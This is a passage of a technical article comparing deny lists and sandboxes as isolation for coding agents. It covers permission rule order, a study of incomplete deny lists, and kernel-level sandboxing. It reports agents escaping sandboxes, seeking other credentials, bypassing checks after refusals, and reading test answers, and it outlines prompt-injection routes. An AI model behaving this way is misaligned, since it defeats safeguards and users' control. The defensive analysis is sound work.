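# Deny List or Sandbox: Choosing Isolation for Coding Agents by Threat

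## What do deny lists and sandboxes do to a coding agent's commands?

A coding agent is a language model that uses a program on a developer's machine or a server to read and edit source code and run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. The developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through the project's files and runs the programs a developer would, such as test runners, compilers, package managers and version control. Some of those programs can delete files or send data over the internet, so the makers of coding agents provide ways to restrict them. One is a deny list, a set of patterns that the agent's software checks, refusing any command or file access that matches one. Another is a sandbox, in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and network addresses that a running process can reach.

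### What a command can reach

A language model produces only text. A second program, the harness, carries out the model's requests and applies the permission rules. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the harness gives the model a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing one, searching the web or running a shell command. The model writes a request for one of them, and the harness executes it and adds the output to the text that the model reads before its next step. One instruction can lead to dozens of actions. Told to fix failing tests, for example, Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the suite again.

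The harness normally starts these commands under the user's own account. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, noted in July 2026 that agents run as the person using them, as most programs on the machine do. The operating system therefore gives a command that a model requested the same rights as one that the developer typed. As Anthropic writes in its guide, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Such a command can read the project, SSH keys (files that log the user in to other machines), saved cloud passwords and any access tokens in the settings that a new process inherits. It can also alter or delete anything the user could, and connect to any address the user could.

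That access is hard to trim in advance because nobody knows what the agent will need. OpenAI says it rejected one strong form of isolation for Codex on Windows as too narrow, because Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever other programs it decides to use. It also rejected a disposable virtual machine because the agent has to work with the user's actual files and tools.

### One test run, from request to process

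Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test in a JavaScript project. Early on, the model outputs a request to run the shell command `npm test`, but the command has not started yet. Once it starts, the package manager npm will run whatever test script the project defines.

The harness compares the request with three sets of patterns. Deny rules refuse an action. Ask rules bring up a permission prompt, where the user must approve the action before it runs. Allow rules (together, the allow list) let an action run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, Claude Code checks the rules in the order deny, ask, allow, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if the user denies every command of Amazon's cloud tool, a separate rule that allows one harmless listing command has no effect. Docker's *Permissions* gives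 the order as deny, allow, ask. Both products check the deny list first, so a match there overrides any ask or allow rule.

No deny rule in this project mentions tests. If the developer has never run tests through the agent, no ask or allow rule matches either, and the outcome depends on the permission mode, which is set for the whole session. In Manual mode, a prompt shows the command and the description "Run the test suite". The user can approve the command, approve it along with future commands that begin the same way, switch to auto mode, or refuse. The second option saves an allow rule, and from then on the harness runs the tests in that repository without a prompt. Auto mode replaces the prompt with classifier review, in which a second model allows or blocks the proposed action. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode. Anthropic built it to counter approval fatigue, in which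 users pay less attention as they answer more prompts.

The harness does all of this checking, and instructions to the model do not change it. Writing "never push code" in the project's notes influences what the model attempts, but it does not make the harness refuse a push, as a deny rule would.

The harness, though, matches its patterns against the text of the command as the model wrote it, after splitting chained commands and stripping certain common wrappers, such as a time limit placed in front of the real command. The same program can start in a form that the pattern does not describe, so Anthropic's documentation says that a deny rule covers the usual invocation and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

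If the developer approves `npm test`, the harness passes it to the operating system, which starts a process, and the deny list is not consulted again for this command. npm looks up what "test" means in this project and launches the test runner. The runner loads the project's code and its dependencies, many of them written by strangers, and may launch more processes. Any of these processes can open files and network connections without sending the harness a new request to check. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* say that the rules govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start. Scott Logic makes the same point about code the agent itself has written. An agent that cannot run its own code can do little useful work, but that code can do things the rules would have refused as direct requests.

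Suppose one of the tests has a bug in its clean-up step and tries to delete a folder in the developer's home directory. Even if the developer has a deny rule against deleting that folder, the rule does not match, because the text the harness checked was `npm test`.

With a sandbox, the harness starts the same command inside a boundary that the operating system enforces for as long as the process runs. Under the defaults in Anthropic's shell sandbox documentation, a command can write to the project's working directory, a temporary directory and any others the user has added. It can read almost the entire computer, including credential files unless the user blocks access to them. It starts with no approved network addresses, and the first attempt to contact a new one is held until it is approved or denied. Every process that the command launches inherits these limits. When the faulty test tries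 to delete the folder, the operating system returns an error, regardless of which program made the attempt or what the original command looked like.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it, while Codex applies one in its default permissions mode. Git, package managers and test runners that the agent starts also run inside the Codex sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

A developer can use both controls together, in which case the deny rules check a command before the sandbox confines it. With Claude Code's sandbox on, the harness still refuses anything that matches a deny rule. By default it runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt, because the boundary is meant to make approval unnecessary. The test run would pass the deny rules, start without a prompt, and stay confined until it ended. Permission rules apply to all but one of the harness's tools, whereas the shell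 sandbox applies only to shell commands and their descendant processes. The University of Vermont's IT department tells its users that a sandbox setting that blocks reads does not restrict the harness's built-in file reader. A deny rule on reading the same path does restrict it, and Claude Code also adds that path to the sandbox's limits.

### Accidents and attacks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists four reasons an agent might request or set off something dangerous, and illustrates some of them with incidents from an internal log.

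The most ordinary threat is an overeager agent, which understands the user's goal and tries to serve it but goes further than the user would approve. In one logged case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. In another, the agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use.

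In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent misjudges how far its action reaches. For example, it may assume a resource is part of a test set-up when other people depend on it. One case in the log roughly fits this description. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name on a shared cluster, even though that job could have been a colleague's.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that the agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. For example, a project file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". An agent that obeys will do so on the user's machine, with the user's permissions.

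The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues its own goal. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each new model for it. Its later post, *How we contain Claude across products*, suggests that misalignment is harder to distinguish from overeager help than the list implies. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company describes this pattern as working around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

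When choosing a guard, threats can be grouped into accidents, which include overeager help and honest mistakes, and attacks, which include prompt injection and misaligned models. In an accident, nobody intends the harm or shapes the command to get past a guard, so an agent that wrongly deletes a folder will probably use its usual delete command. In an attack, an outsider who planted the text or the model itself is pursuing the forbidden result, and can search for a form of the action that no deny-list pattern covers.

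A deny list depends heavily on this difference because it has to identify a command by its wording. The Austin slides describe deny patterns as guardrails against accidents, not as security against a determined subprocess. A sandbox depends on the difference much less, because the operating system checks a path or an address against the sandbox's limits, and the result is the same whatever led to the attempt. Anthropic gives the example of a credential that never enters the sandbox, so no careless user, inventive model or attacker can extract it from there.

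The cause of a harmful action matters because it affects how likely a guard is to catch it. Anthropic says the defence in all four cases is to block the action, but a guard can only block what it catches. The categories do overlap, however. An overeager agent that tries another route after a refusal has no malicious motive, but from the guard's side it behaves a good deal like an attacker. Anthropic's later post instead divides the cases into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and outside attackers. That scheme identifies where a harmful action began, which is useful after an incident, but it groups clumsy models with scheming ones, and a deny list is much more likely to stop a clumsy one.

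### Ways in, ways out, and how much is at stake

Prompt injection reaches an agent through outside content, which is any text or code the agent takes in that someone other than the user or their team could have written or changed. One example is a bug report from a stranger on a public project. NVIDIA's examples include repositories, pull requests (changes that someone proposes to a project), a project's recorded history, the instruction files that agents load, and the replies of connected tools. Even a trustworthy tool can return untrustworthy content. Anthropic points out that a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a project description with planted instructions into the model's context. The test run also brings in outside content, because the output of `npm test` goes back to the model and a dependency's author partly controls that output.

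Egress control limits the network destinations to which a process can send data. If a test run could reach only the public package registry, a malicious dependency that tried to upload an SSH key to an unknown server would fail to connect. OpenAI keeps Codex's network access off by default for commands on the user's own machine. File limits and egress control depend on each other. When Anthropic introduced its sandbox, it argued that an agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys if the network were open, and could escape the sandbox and regain network access if the file system were open.

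Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. An agent that can only read a database might leak its contents, while one that can also write to the live database could wipe them too. Anthropic divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, and reports that better models and safeguards have reduced the likelihood while wider access has increased the possible damage. Sandboxes and egress controls cap the damage. A deny list mostly reduces the likelihood by making the listed actions rarer, but it leaves the agent's access unchanged, so the blast radius hardly shrinks.

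The amount and kind of protection a task needs depend on four factors. The first is how much outside content the agent reads. An agent that renames functions in a team's own code reads little, while one that sorts incoming bug reports on a public project reads almost nothing else. The second is whether anyone can inspect that content before the agent acts on it. A person can read a ten-line patch but not the full text of every dependency, and in an unattended session, where no one watches or approves the agent's actions, no one is there to read even the patch. The third is trust in the sources, meaning how confident the user can be in the people who wrote the content or could have altered it. The fourth is friction, the time and attention a protection takes through prompts, blocked legitimate work, set-up and upkeep. Friction affects safety as well as comfort, because users tired of permission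 prompts can turn them off altogether in Claude Code. Anthropic names that option and the sandbox as the two ways users escape approval fatigue.

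## What does a deny list stop, and what does it miss?

A deny list blocks a command when the text the model wrote matches one of the list's patterns. Which commands it catches depends first on how the harness compares patterns with commands.

### How a rule matches

In Claude Code, a shell rule without a wildcard matches one exact command. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces. Anthropic advises users to write out the program and its subcommand and put the asterisk after them. For example, denying `git push *` blocks commands that begin with `git push`, which sends local changes to a shared server, but it misses the same push written another way. A space before the asterisk also changes what a rule covers. `ls *` matches the command that lists a folder's contents, with any arguments, while `ls*` also matches `lsof`, a different program. Docker also supports wildcards, and its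 documentation shows a rule that blocks any shell command starting with `sudo`, the prefix for running something with administrator rights.

Rules for files match paths. In Claude Code, a bare file name matches at any depth below the folder where the rule applies, so one rule can cover every file called `.env`, a common name for files that hold passwords and settings. Claude Code reads a pattern with a single leading slash relative to a folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule, not as an absolute path. A developer who denies `/secrets/**` in their personal settings therefore protects a folder inside Claude Code's own settings directory and leaves the project's `secrets` folder readable. A deny rule on reading covers only the built-in file tools, the shell's file commands that Claude Code recognises, and files that a command names as its input or output. It does not stop a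 script from opening the file itself.

When a command or path is ambiguous, Claude Code applies deny rules more broadly than allow rules. It refuses a chain of commands if any one of them is forbidden, and runs the chain without a prompt only if every command is allowed. For a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, a deny rule applies if either the link or its target matches, and an allow rule applies only if both do. UT Austin's slides include a case that explains this caution, in which a link inside the project points to a file outside it.

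Checking deny rules before allow rules prevents a hasty approval from overriding them. Users save allow rules while they answer prompts, often in the middle of other work, and a narrow allow rule could otherwise permit something that the user or an employer had blocked with a broad deny rule. The University of Vermont tells its staff that they cannot re-allow what a deny rule in centrally managed settings forbids. On a personal machine without managed settings or a business login, however, a "mod" (an add-on that the user installs) can approve a call that a deny rule blocks, according to Anthropic.

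A deny rule can also name a whole tool. Claude Code then removes the tool from the model's context, so the model cannot call it. Denying the shell tool this way avoids the gaps that patterns leave, but the agent can then no longer run tests. Developers write patterns because they want to block a small part of the shell and keep the rest.

### Everything the list leaves out

When no deny rule matches a command, the other rules and the permission mode determine how the harness handles it, as with the test run.

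A deny list goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. The principle is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it, because the designers of a large system will overlook something. If they forget a rule that grants access, a legitimate user is locked out and soon complains, but if they forget one that refuses access, someone gets in and, in normal use, nobody may notice. Likewise, a developer who forgets to put the test command on a coding agent's allow list finds out at the next prompt, but one who leaves a dangerous command off the deny list may find out only after the agent has run it.

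Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and treated a violation as a reason to examine the design more closely. A deny list need not set the default for the whole system. In Claude Code's Manual mode, an unlisted command normally brings up a permission prompt unless it belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands. The harness also prompts the user when it cannot fully parse a command. The user therefore decides by default, and the deny list blocks a few commands outright so that a tired user cannot approve them.

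That changes when commands run without a prompt, which is a common reason for writing a deny list. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a July 2025 post on the Cursor forum, a user of the code editor described keeping a large deny list so that the editor's built-in agent could run everything else automatically. In such a set-up, the list is the only check between the model's request and the operating system, and any command the user did not think to list will run.

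Chen and Lin (2026) argue in *One Goal, Many Commands* that the deny list provides most of the protection even where users still see approval prompts. They cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of requests, and conclude that the prompt has largely become a second allow list. The figure is weaker evidence than they suggest, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly all requests were harmless. Still, the less carefully users review requests, the more protection depends on the deny list.

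### Form and effect

Chen and Lin of Ohio State University also define exactly what makes a deny list incomplete. A rule is a yes-or-no test of the form of a command and its arguments, applied before the command runs. Harm comes from what the command does when it runs, which they model as a change in the computer's state, such as a file no longer existing. Commands that look nothing alike can cause the same change, so a deny list can block one and miss another.

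In set notation, let *E* be all the commands, with their arguments, that produce a given effect on a given machine, and let *B* be all the commands that the list refuses. The list addresses the effect if *E* and *B* have at least one member in common. It fully blocks the effect only if, in addition,

*E* ⊆ *B*,

that is, if every command that produces the effect is one that the list refuses. A single member of *E* outside *B* makes the list incomplete for that effect.

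The author of a list controls only *B*. *E* depends on the programs on the machine and everything they can do, so it grows whenever somebody installs a new tool. A command in the gap can run an ordinary program as its makers intended, without exploiting a bug. Better pattern matching would not close the gap, because Chen and Lin already assume that the harness applies every rule flawlessly. Their problem, a different program with the same effect, adds to those that Anthropic documents, in which the same program starts in another form or a process acts without a request reaching the harness.

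### How complete are real lists?

To see how common such gaps are, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 deny lists from public projects on GitHub (one passage of the paper says 1,731). The lists contained 13,332 rules, or about eight each. A thousand of the lists were for Claude Code, drawn at random from more than 24,000 projects, and the rest were for Codex and an open-source agent called OpenCode. The researchers studied seven effects on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner. For each effect, they took the lists that block at least one command producing it and checked whether each list missed another command that does the same. They counted a missed command only if it had produced the effect in a test run.

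The share of deny lists that were incomplete ranged from 69.0% to 98.6% across seven effects, such as reading files. Each percentage is calculated from its own set of lists. A list with no rule against reading files does not count as incomplete for reading, because the researchers assume its author did not care about preventing it. The paper's summary gives the range as though it described all the lists, so a reader could easily mistake it for one estimate with a margin of error.

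The number of commands needed to complete a deny list varies far more between effects. The paper's headline average of 217 commands to add applies only to reading.

| Effect on a file | Fewest commands to add | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Creating | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Writing | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Deleting | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copying | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Changing the owner | 7 | 11 | 12 |
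| Changing permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Among the incomplete lists that address reading, the most thorough still missed 200 commands and the least thorough missed 222, so extra care made little difference. Deletion, which more lists address than any other effect, needs 54 more commands on average. Closing all of a list's gaps, across every effect it addresses, takes 180 more commands on average and up to 603. That average is lower than for reading alone, presumably because many lists address only deletion. For changing permissions, three more commands would typically close the known gaps. A deny list can come close to complete for a narrow effect on a machine whose programs rarely change.

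For four of the seven effects, projects with at least a thousand GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) had the lowest share of incomplete lists, although that share never fell below 44.4%. Only eleven lists came from these projects, too few to support much of a conclusion. More than nine in ten of all the lists came from projects with under a hundred stars.

Chen and Lin also examined why lists miss programs. For most effects, though not for deletion, lists were more likely to miss programs that fewer people install, which suggests that list authors did not know about them. Programs with several effects also got past more lists, a median of 664 compared with 281 for programs with one effect. Chen and Lin interpret this as a sign that list authors deliberately leave out versatile programs to preserve their harmless uses. They may be right, but the tally adds up all seven effects, so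 a versatile program had more chances to be counted.

The percentages have two sources of error. The first is that the researchers did not ask any author what a list was for. They inferred it from the rules, assuming that someone who denies one command with a certain effect wants to block that effect. They argue that an author who feared an effect would be unlikely to overlook every command that causes it, and that authors keep lists short to avoid hindering work. The Cursor user with the long list is a counterexample, having denied a package manager because the agent kept starting a development server at unwanted moments. Chen and Lin's method would treat that rule as an attempt to block whatever the package manager can do to files, and the list would almost certainly fail, which would inflate the failure rates. The second source of error lowers the rates, because the researchers surely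 did not find every command the lists miss. They describe their counts as a lower bound.

The study also tested only files on one standard Linux system. It left out the network, so it has no figure for lists meant to stop an agent from uploading a password, the harm that most needs stopping when an attacker is involved. There is no obvious reason those lists would be more complete than the ones tested.

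### The usual command and the chosen one

Chen and Lin judge a deny list by its worst case, so a list fails if even one command is unlisted, however unlikely an agent is to use it. Someone who worries about accidents needs to know the average case, which is how often the command the agent picks is on the list. A list that does very well on average can still have no value in the worst case.

Suppose ten commands on a machine have the same harmful effect. An agent that mistakenly tries to produce that effect uses one of three familiar commands 95% of the time and one of the other seven 5% of the time. A deny list with three rules, one for each familiar command, stops 95% of accidental first attempts.

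An attacker who can choose the command will choose one of the seven that the list doesn't block. Chen and Lin assume that the attacker knows the list, which is realistic because many projects publish it alongside their code. Six more rules would raise the share of accidents stopped by less than five percentage points, and they wouldn't stop this attacker, who could still use the one remaining command.

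Even the 95% depends on what the agent does after a refusal. Suppose that after 20% of refusals it tries an unlisted route to the same effect, and that the route works. Out of 100 attempts, 5 use an unlisted command from the start. The list refuses the other 95, but in 19 of those cases the agent gets there another way. The harm occurs 24 times, and the list has stopped 76% of the attempts. In general, if the list covers a share *p* of first attempts and the agent goes around a share *r* of refusals, the list stops

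*p*(1 − *r*) = 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

In this formula, reducing how often the agent works around a refusal helps more than adding rules. Halving the share of refusals it works around, from 20% to 10%, raises the result to 85.5%, while adding rules until the list covers 97% of first attempts raises it only to 77.6%.

All these numbers are made up, and Chen and Lin's study can't be used to replace them because it counted which commands exist, not how often agents use them. But agents do retry. Anthropic has logged a case in which a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent ran it again with an option to skip the check. The Cursor user reported that the agent had started the denied package manager by writing the command in a slightly different form, with no apparent attacker. It is unclear from the post whether the agent had been refused first or happened to write the command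 that way.

### Why a refusal should go back to the user

When a deny list blocks a command, the model reads the refusal as more text and continues with the unfinished task. Because the listed commands fail, the next one it tries for the same purpose is likely to be one the list doesn't cover. A deny list can anticipate the agent's first attempt, which reflects its habits. The list is weakest against later attempts, when the agent searches for whatever still works, much as an attacker would.

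A refusal also leaves it unclear what the user meant to forbid, which only the user can settle. They may have meant to forbid the effect, in which case every other route to it is also wrong. Or they may have objected only to that command, as with the package manager that kept starting a server, and would welcome another route. The deny-list pattern is the same in both cases, so the harness cannot distinguish them. The model has to guess, and having an unfinished task biases it towards the answer that lets it continue.

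So the agent should stop, report what it tried and why, and let the user decide. Claude Code does something close to this at its permission prompts. According to Anthropic, if the user answers "No" without a comment in the main conversation, Claude Code ends the agent's turn. If the user adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues. For a command that is sometimes right, a developer at the keyboard can therefore write an ask rule instead of a deny rule and decide each time, even in auto mode. Cursor involves the user later. When its classifier blocks a call, the agent can try another approach, and the user sees a prompt only if the agent decides that the original action makes sense after all. This interrupts the user less often, but it lets the agent look for a workaround before the user knows about the block.

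When a deny list blocks a command in an unattended session, nobody is there to answer a question about it. The closest substitute for asking is to end the run, or to skip that step and record it. Neither helps against an attack that begins with an unlisted command, because the deny list doesn't block that command and there is no refusal to report.

### Cursor drops its deny list

In 2025 Cursor removed the deny list for auto-run, the setting that lets its agent run commands without asking. Cursor's *Changelog* for version 1.3 lists "Improved security by removing denylist (in favor of allowlists) for auto-run". In *Executes commands without permission*, a user called positron reported a problem with a build of that version dated 23 July 2025, and a reply on the forum, apparently from a staff member, mentioned that the "denylist is being deprecated". Neither statement identifies the weakness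 that prompted the change or connects the change with the report about the package manager.

The change follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, because under an allow list a command that nobody thought of needs approval. Some users still missed the old setting. In *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, one asked for high-risk commands to need permission every time and for safe ones to run automatically. An allow list can provide nearly that, and the user doesn't have to think of every high-risk command in advance.

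But an allow rule also tests the form of a command, and Cursor did not claim that the change had solved that problem. In October 2025 Cursor wrote that it did not consider the allow list a security control, and that ways around it might exist. By May 2026 it had changed the wording to "not a security guarantee". Allow rules are weak when a program has many uses, because a rule added for a harmless use can allow the others too. Anthropic gives the example of programs that start other programs inside a prepared environment. A broad rule that allows one of these also allows whatever the model asks it to start.

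Anthropic tries to limit that danger in auto mode by setting aside allow rules that would let the model run arbitrary code, which requires a list of programs that can do so. Anthropic conceded in March 2026 that any such list will inevitably be incomplete. Chen and Lin then tested the list, found that it omitted a common program, and reported the omission to Anthropic. The omission matters less than a gap in an ordinary deny list because it has an effect only if the user has also written an allow rule for that program. Still, it shows that people who know the product well missed a common program even though they expected the list to be incomplete.

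By August 2026 Cursor could run shell commands in a sandbox that limited file and network access, and it had a classifier review those that needed wider access. Anthropic likewise refers users to its sandbox when a limit must hold however a command is written. It calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to confine a download program to one website, which does not match the same address written in another form or an address elsewhere that redirects to that website. It advises users to deny the usual download programs, let the agent fetch pages through a built-in tool that checks the site's name, and add the sandbox's network limits, because the deny rules alone will not catch every form of a command. UT Austin's slides describe permission rules as fine control on top of real isolation, and as the only layer a user has when the sandbox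 is off.

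## What does a sandbox enforce, and what does it leave open?

A sandbox restricts the process that a command starts, however the command is worded. This works because an ordinary program cannot write to a disk or send data over a network by itself. It has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a request known as a system call. A restriction at that point applies to any program that the command starts, including obscure ones missing from a deny list.

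### From a command to the disk

Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests in a sandbox, and one test tries to add a line to the developer's shell startup file. That file is in the home directory, outside the project, and the shell runs it whenever the developer opens a terminal.

On macOS, coding agents use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the operating system. Before the tests start, the harness writes a profile of what the process may read and write, and macOS runs the tests under that profile. When the test tries to open the start-up file for writing, the kernel checks the file's path against the profile, finds no permission to write there, and returns the error "Operation not permitted", leaving the file unchanged. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, explains that Cursor generates the profile from the project's and the organisation's settings and a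 list of files the user wants hidden from the agent. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016 and could remove it, though Chrome depends on it too.

Linux has no single equivalent, so agent makers combine several features. Bubblewrap starts a process with its own view of the file system. It can make the project writable and the rest of the disk read-only, so that the test's attempt fails with the error "Read-only file system". Landlock and seccomp are both parts of the kernel. Landlock attaches file rules directly to a process, while seccomp filters system calls by kind. Haugland points out that a seccomp filter cannot easily access a file's path. It can therefore block a dangerous type of system call, but it is poorly suited to allowing writes in one folder and refusing them in another.

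The combination differs between products and changes over time. Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp, with bubblewrap as a fallback. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) reports that Codex also used Landlock and seccomp in November 2025, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now lists bubblewrap and seccomp. Claude Code uses bubblewrap, with optional seccomp to block certain channels to other programs on the same machine.

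Some files inside the project also need protection, because other programs treat them as instructions. A Git hook, for example, is a script that Git runs at events such as a commit. If a sandboxed command could write one, the developer's next commit might run it with the developer's full rights. Codex makes the project's whole `.git` folder read-only. Claude Code blocks writes to the hooks and to its own settings files, and the user can lift that protection only by turning off file isolation entirely. Anthropic documents a gap in its standalone sandbox program. On Linux, the program builds its list of protected files once, at launch, so it does not cover a repository that the agent creates later. On macOS, it checks each write as it happens.

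If the sandbox blocks a write and the model tries a different command to make it, the kernel refuses that one too, so the workaround that defeats a deny list fails. In early tests, Cursor's agent kept retrying the same command without asking for wider access. After Cursor changed the harness to show which limit had caused the failure, the agent recovered much better. It could then do without the write or ask to run the command outside the sandbox, a request that needs its own safeguards.

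### From a command to the network

A rule about files can be a list of folders, but a useful network rule has to distinguish one website from another. Claude Code uses a proxy for this, a program that relays connections and runs on the user's machine outside the sandbox. Anthropic describes the sequence, which for a package manager that wants to download a library goes as follows:

1. The harness starts the package manager with settings that direct its traffic to the proxy.
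2. The package manager gives the proxy the name of the site it wants, such as the public package registry.
3. The proxy looks for that name among the allowed and denied domains. If the name is on neither list, the command normally waits while the user decides.
4. If the site is allowed, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the user's own machine, and otherwise relays the traffic.

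The kernel blocks every route except the proxy. On Linux the command runs in a separate network namespace with no connection to the outside, and on macOS Seatbelt by default blocks connections to anything but the proxy. A program that ignores the proxy settings therefore cannot get around the limit. It cannot connect at all, even to an allowed site, which is why most database drivers fail.

On Windows, OpenAI first tried to restrict Codex's network access without kernel enforcement. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a prototype that pointed the proxy settings at a dead address and placed dummy versions of some network programs ahead of the real ones on the search path. This stopped a lot of ordinary traffic, but any program that opened its own connection got through, and Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". The final design runs commands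 under a separate Windows user account and uses the Windows firewall to block outgoing traffic from that account. It requires administrator rights during set-up, which the prototype did not.

### Why child processes inherit the limits

The operating system attaches a sandbox's restrictions to a process, and its child processes inherit them even if they don't pass through the harness.

The Windows project shows how hard this is to imitate with rules for particular programs. A firewall rule for Codex would not have covered the copies of Git or Python that Codex starts, and a rule for Python would also have blocked the developer's own scripts. The separate user account solved the problem because the commands run under it, whichever programs they start.

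A program already running outside the sandbox does not inherit the sandbox's restrictions. If a sandboxed process can send requests to such a program, the program may do things for it that the sandbox would have blocked. For instance, Anthropic warns that access to the channel that controls Docker (a system for running containers) effectively gives access to the whole machine.

### Five places to put the boundary

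The sandbox around shell commands is the smallest of several options. A container packages a program with its own file system and language tools but normally uses the host's kernel, while a virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel.

| Type | Inside the boundary | Kernel | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-command sandbox | Shell commands and the processes they start | Shared with the host | Built into the agent; on Linux, Claude Code needs two extra packages |
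| Whole-process sandbox | The agent itself, with its file tools, hooks and locally connected tools | Shared with the host | Install a sandbox program and list the folders and sites the agent needs |
| Container | Usually the whole agent, with its own file system and language tools | Normally shared with the host | Docker or similar, an image with the project's tools, and rules for shared folders and network access |
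| Virtual machine | Usually the whole agent and a complete operating system | Its own | Virtual machine software or a rented server, with the project copied or shared into it |
| Cloud session | The session and a copy of the project, on the provider's computers | Separate from the user's machine | An account with the provider and, usually, a connected code repository |

The first column matters because a coding agent does more than run shell commands. Scott Logic distinguishes between an agent that runs its shell commands in a sandbox and a user who runs the whole agent in one. Only the second covers connected tools, which usually use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software.

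The kernel column covers a rarer failure, in which a flaw in a shared kernel could let a process in a container take control of the host. In a virtual machine, the same flaw would give the process control only of the guest system. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes an intermediate option, gVisor, which intercepts a container's system calls and handles them in a separate, restricted kernel. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages, while Codex's run in containers that OpenAI manages.

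Anthropic reports that the well-tested isolation tools in its products (virtual machine software, gVisor and seccomp) were dependable. The parts it built around them failed, including a network proxy that let data out. One company's record is limited evidence about kernel flaws, but it suggests that a developer should check what crosses the sandbox boundary before switching to a stronger one.

A product's label doesn't always show where that boundary lies. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and left code execution inside. It also moved locally installed MCP tools outside, partly because some of them had to work with other programs on the computer.

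### Which agents turn a sandbox on by default?

According to the makers' documentation, checked in autumn 2026 except for a Codex page from June, the defaults differ a good deal.

| Agent | Sandbox at the start | Where commands can write | Network access for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Once on: the project and a temporary folder | Once on: no sites until approved |
| Codex | On | The project and temporary folders | Off |
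| Cursor | On for shell commands in the recommended mode, where possible | The project and temporary folders | A built-in list of package and developer sites |
| Zed | On for the terminal and fetch tools | The project, except `.git` | None |

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses and found the most extensive safety layer in Codex, which combines permission rules, a model that reviews approvals, and sandboxes for three operating systems. The paper did not test how well any of the harnesses resists an attack.

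Even when a user enables a sandbox, commands may run outside it. Claude Code's sandbox does not work on native Windows, so commands there run unprotected. On Windows, Cursor and Zed rely on Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on a Windows machine, while Codex has its own Windows sandbox. If a required package is missing on Linux, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. Users who depend on the sandbox can change a setting so that Claude Code does not start in that case.

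Cursor has the most permissive default network list of the four. It allows more than eighty domains, including github.com and google.com, so that common package managers and language tools work without prompts. Users can instead restrict commands to their own list or allow all network access.

### What NVIDIA's red team requires

In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* listed three controls that the company's AI red team considers mandatory against prompt injection. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

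The first is egress control, because an open connection can let an attacker control the machine in real time and take files out. Processes in the sandbox should reach only known destinations unless a person approves others, and sites the organisation blocks should stay blocked even if the user approves them. The team also recommends restricting DNS lookups, which can carry data out even when ordinary connections fail.

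The second is a ban on writing files outside the workspace, the folder where the agent is working. Files elsewhere, such as the shell start-up file in the earlier example, may run automatically later, without any sandbox. NVIDIA accepts exceptions that a user approves by hand, but not for known sensitive files.

The third is a ban on changing the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are stored. These files can define hooks and connected tools that run outside the sandbox, or instructions that the model reads in every later session. NVIDIA doesn't let the user approve such changes through a prompt, so the user has to edit the files directly. This rule is stricter than the ban on outside writes because configuration files are often inside the project, where the agent can normally write.

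All three controls apply at the level of the operating system. A deny list can still block some actions that the sandbox permits. If a sandbox allows a connection to the team's code server, the operating system does not distinguish downloading changes from publishing them, but a deny rule can block the usual publishing command. NVIDIA says that the three controls should make blocks on particular commands redundant, though a deny list may still help if someone has misconfigured the sandbox. That claim is too strong for actions the sandbox permits. NVIDIA's guidance also sets aside harm from inaccurate output, so its claim is mainly about attackers.

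The list is based on the team's experience, without measurements of how many attacks each control stops, but it is a standard for comparing products. Codex's defaults meet the first two requirements for shell commands. Claude Code's sandbox does too, if the user turns it on and approves sites carefully. Cursor's long default list of permitted destinations fits poorly with NVIDIA's advice to keep them narrow. On the third requirement, the macOS profile Cursor published in February 2026 protected most of its configuration but left some folders for the agent's rules and skills writable.

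The mandatory controls do not cover file reads. The team recommends but does not require that organisations block reads outside the workspace, keep secrets away from the agent, use a separate kernel and clear out old sandboxes.

### Secrets a command can read

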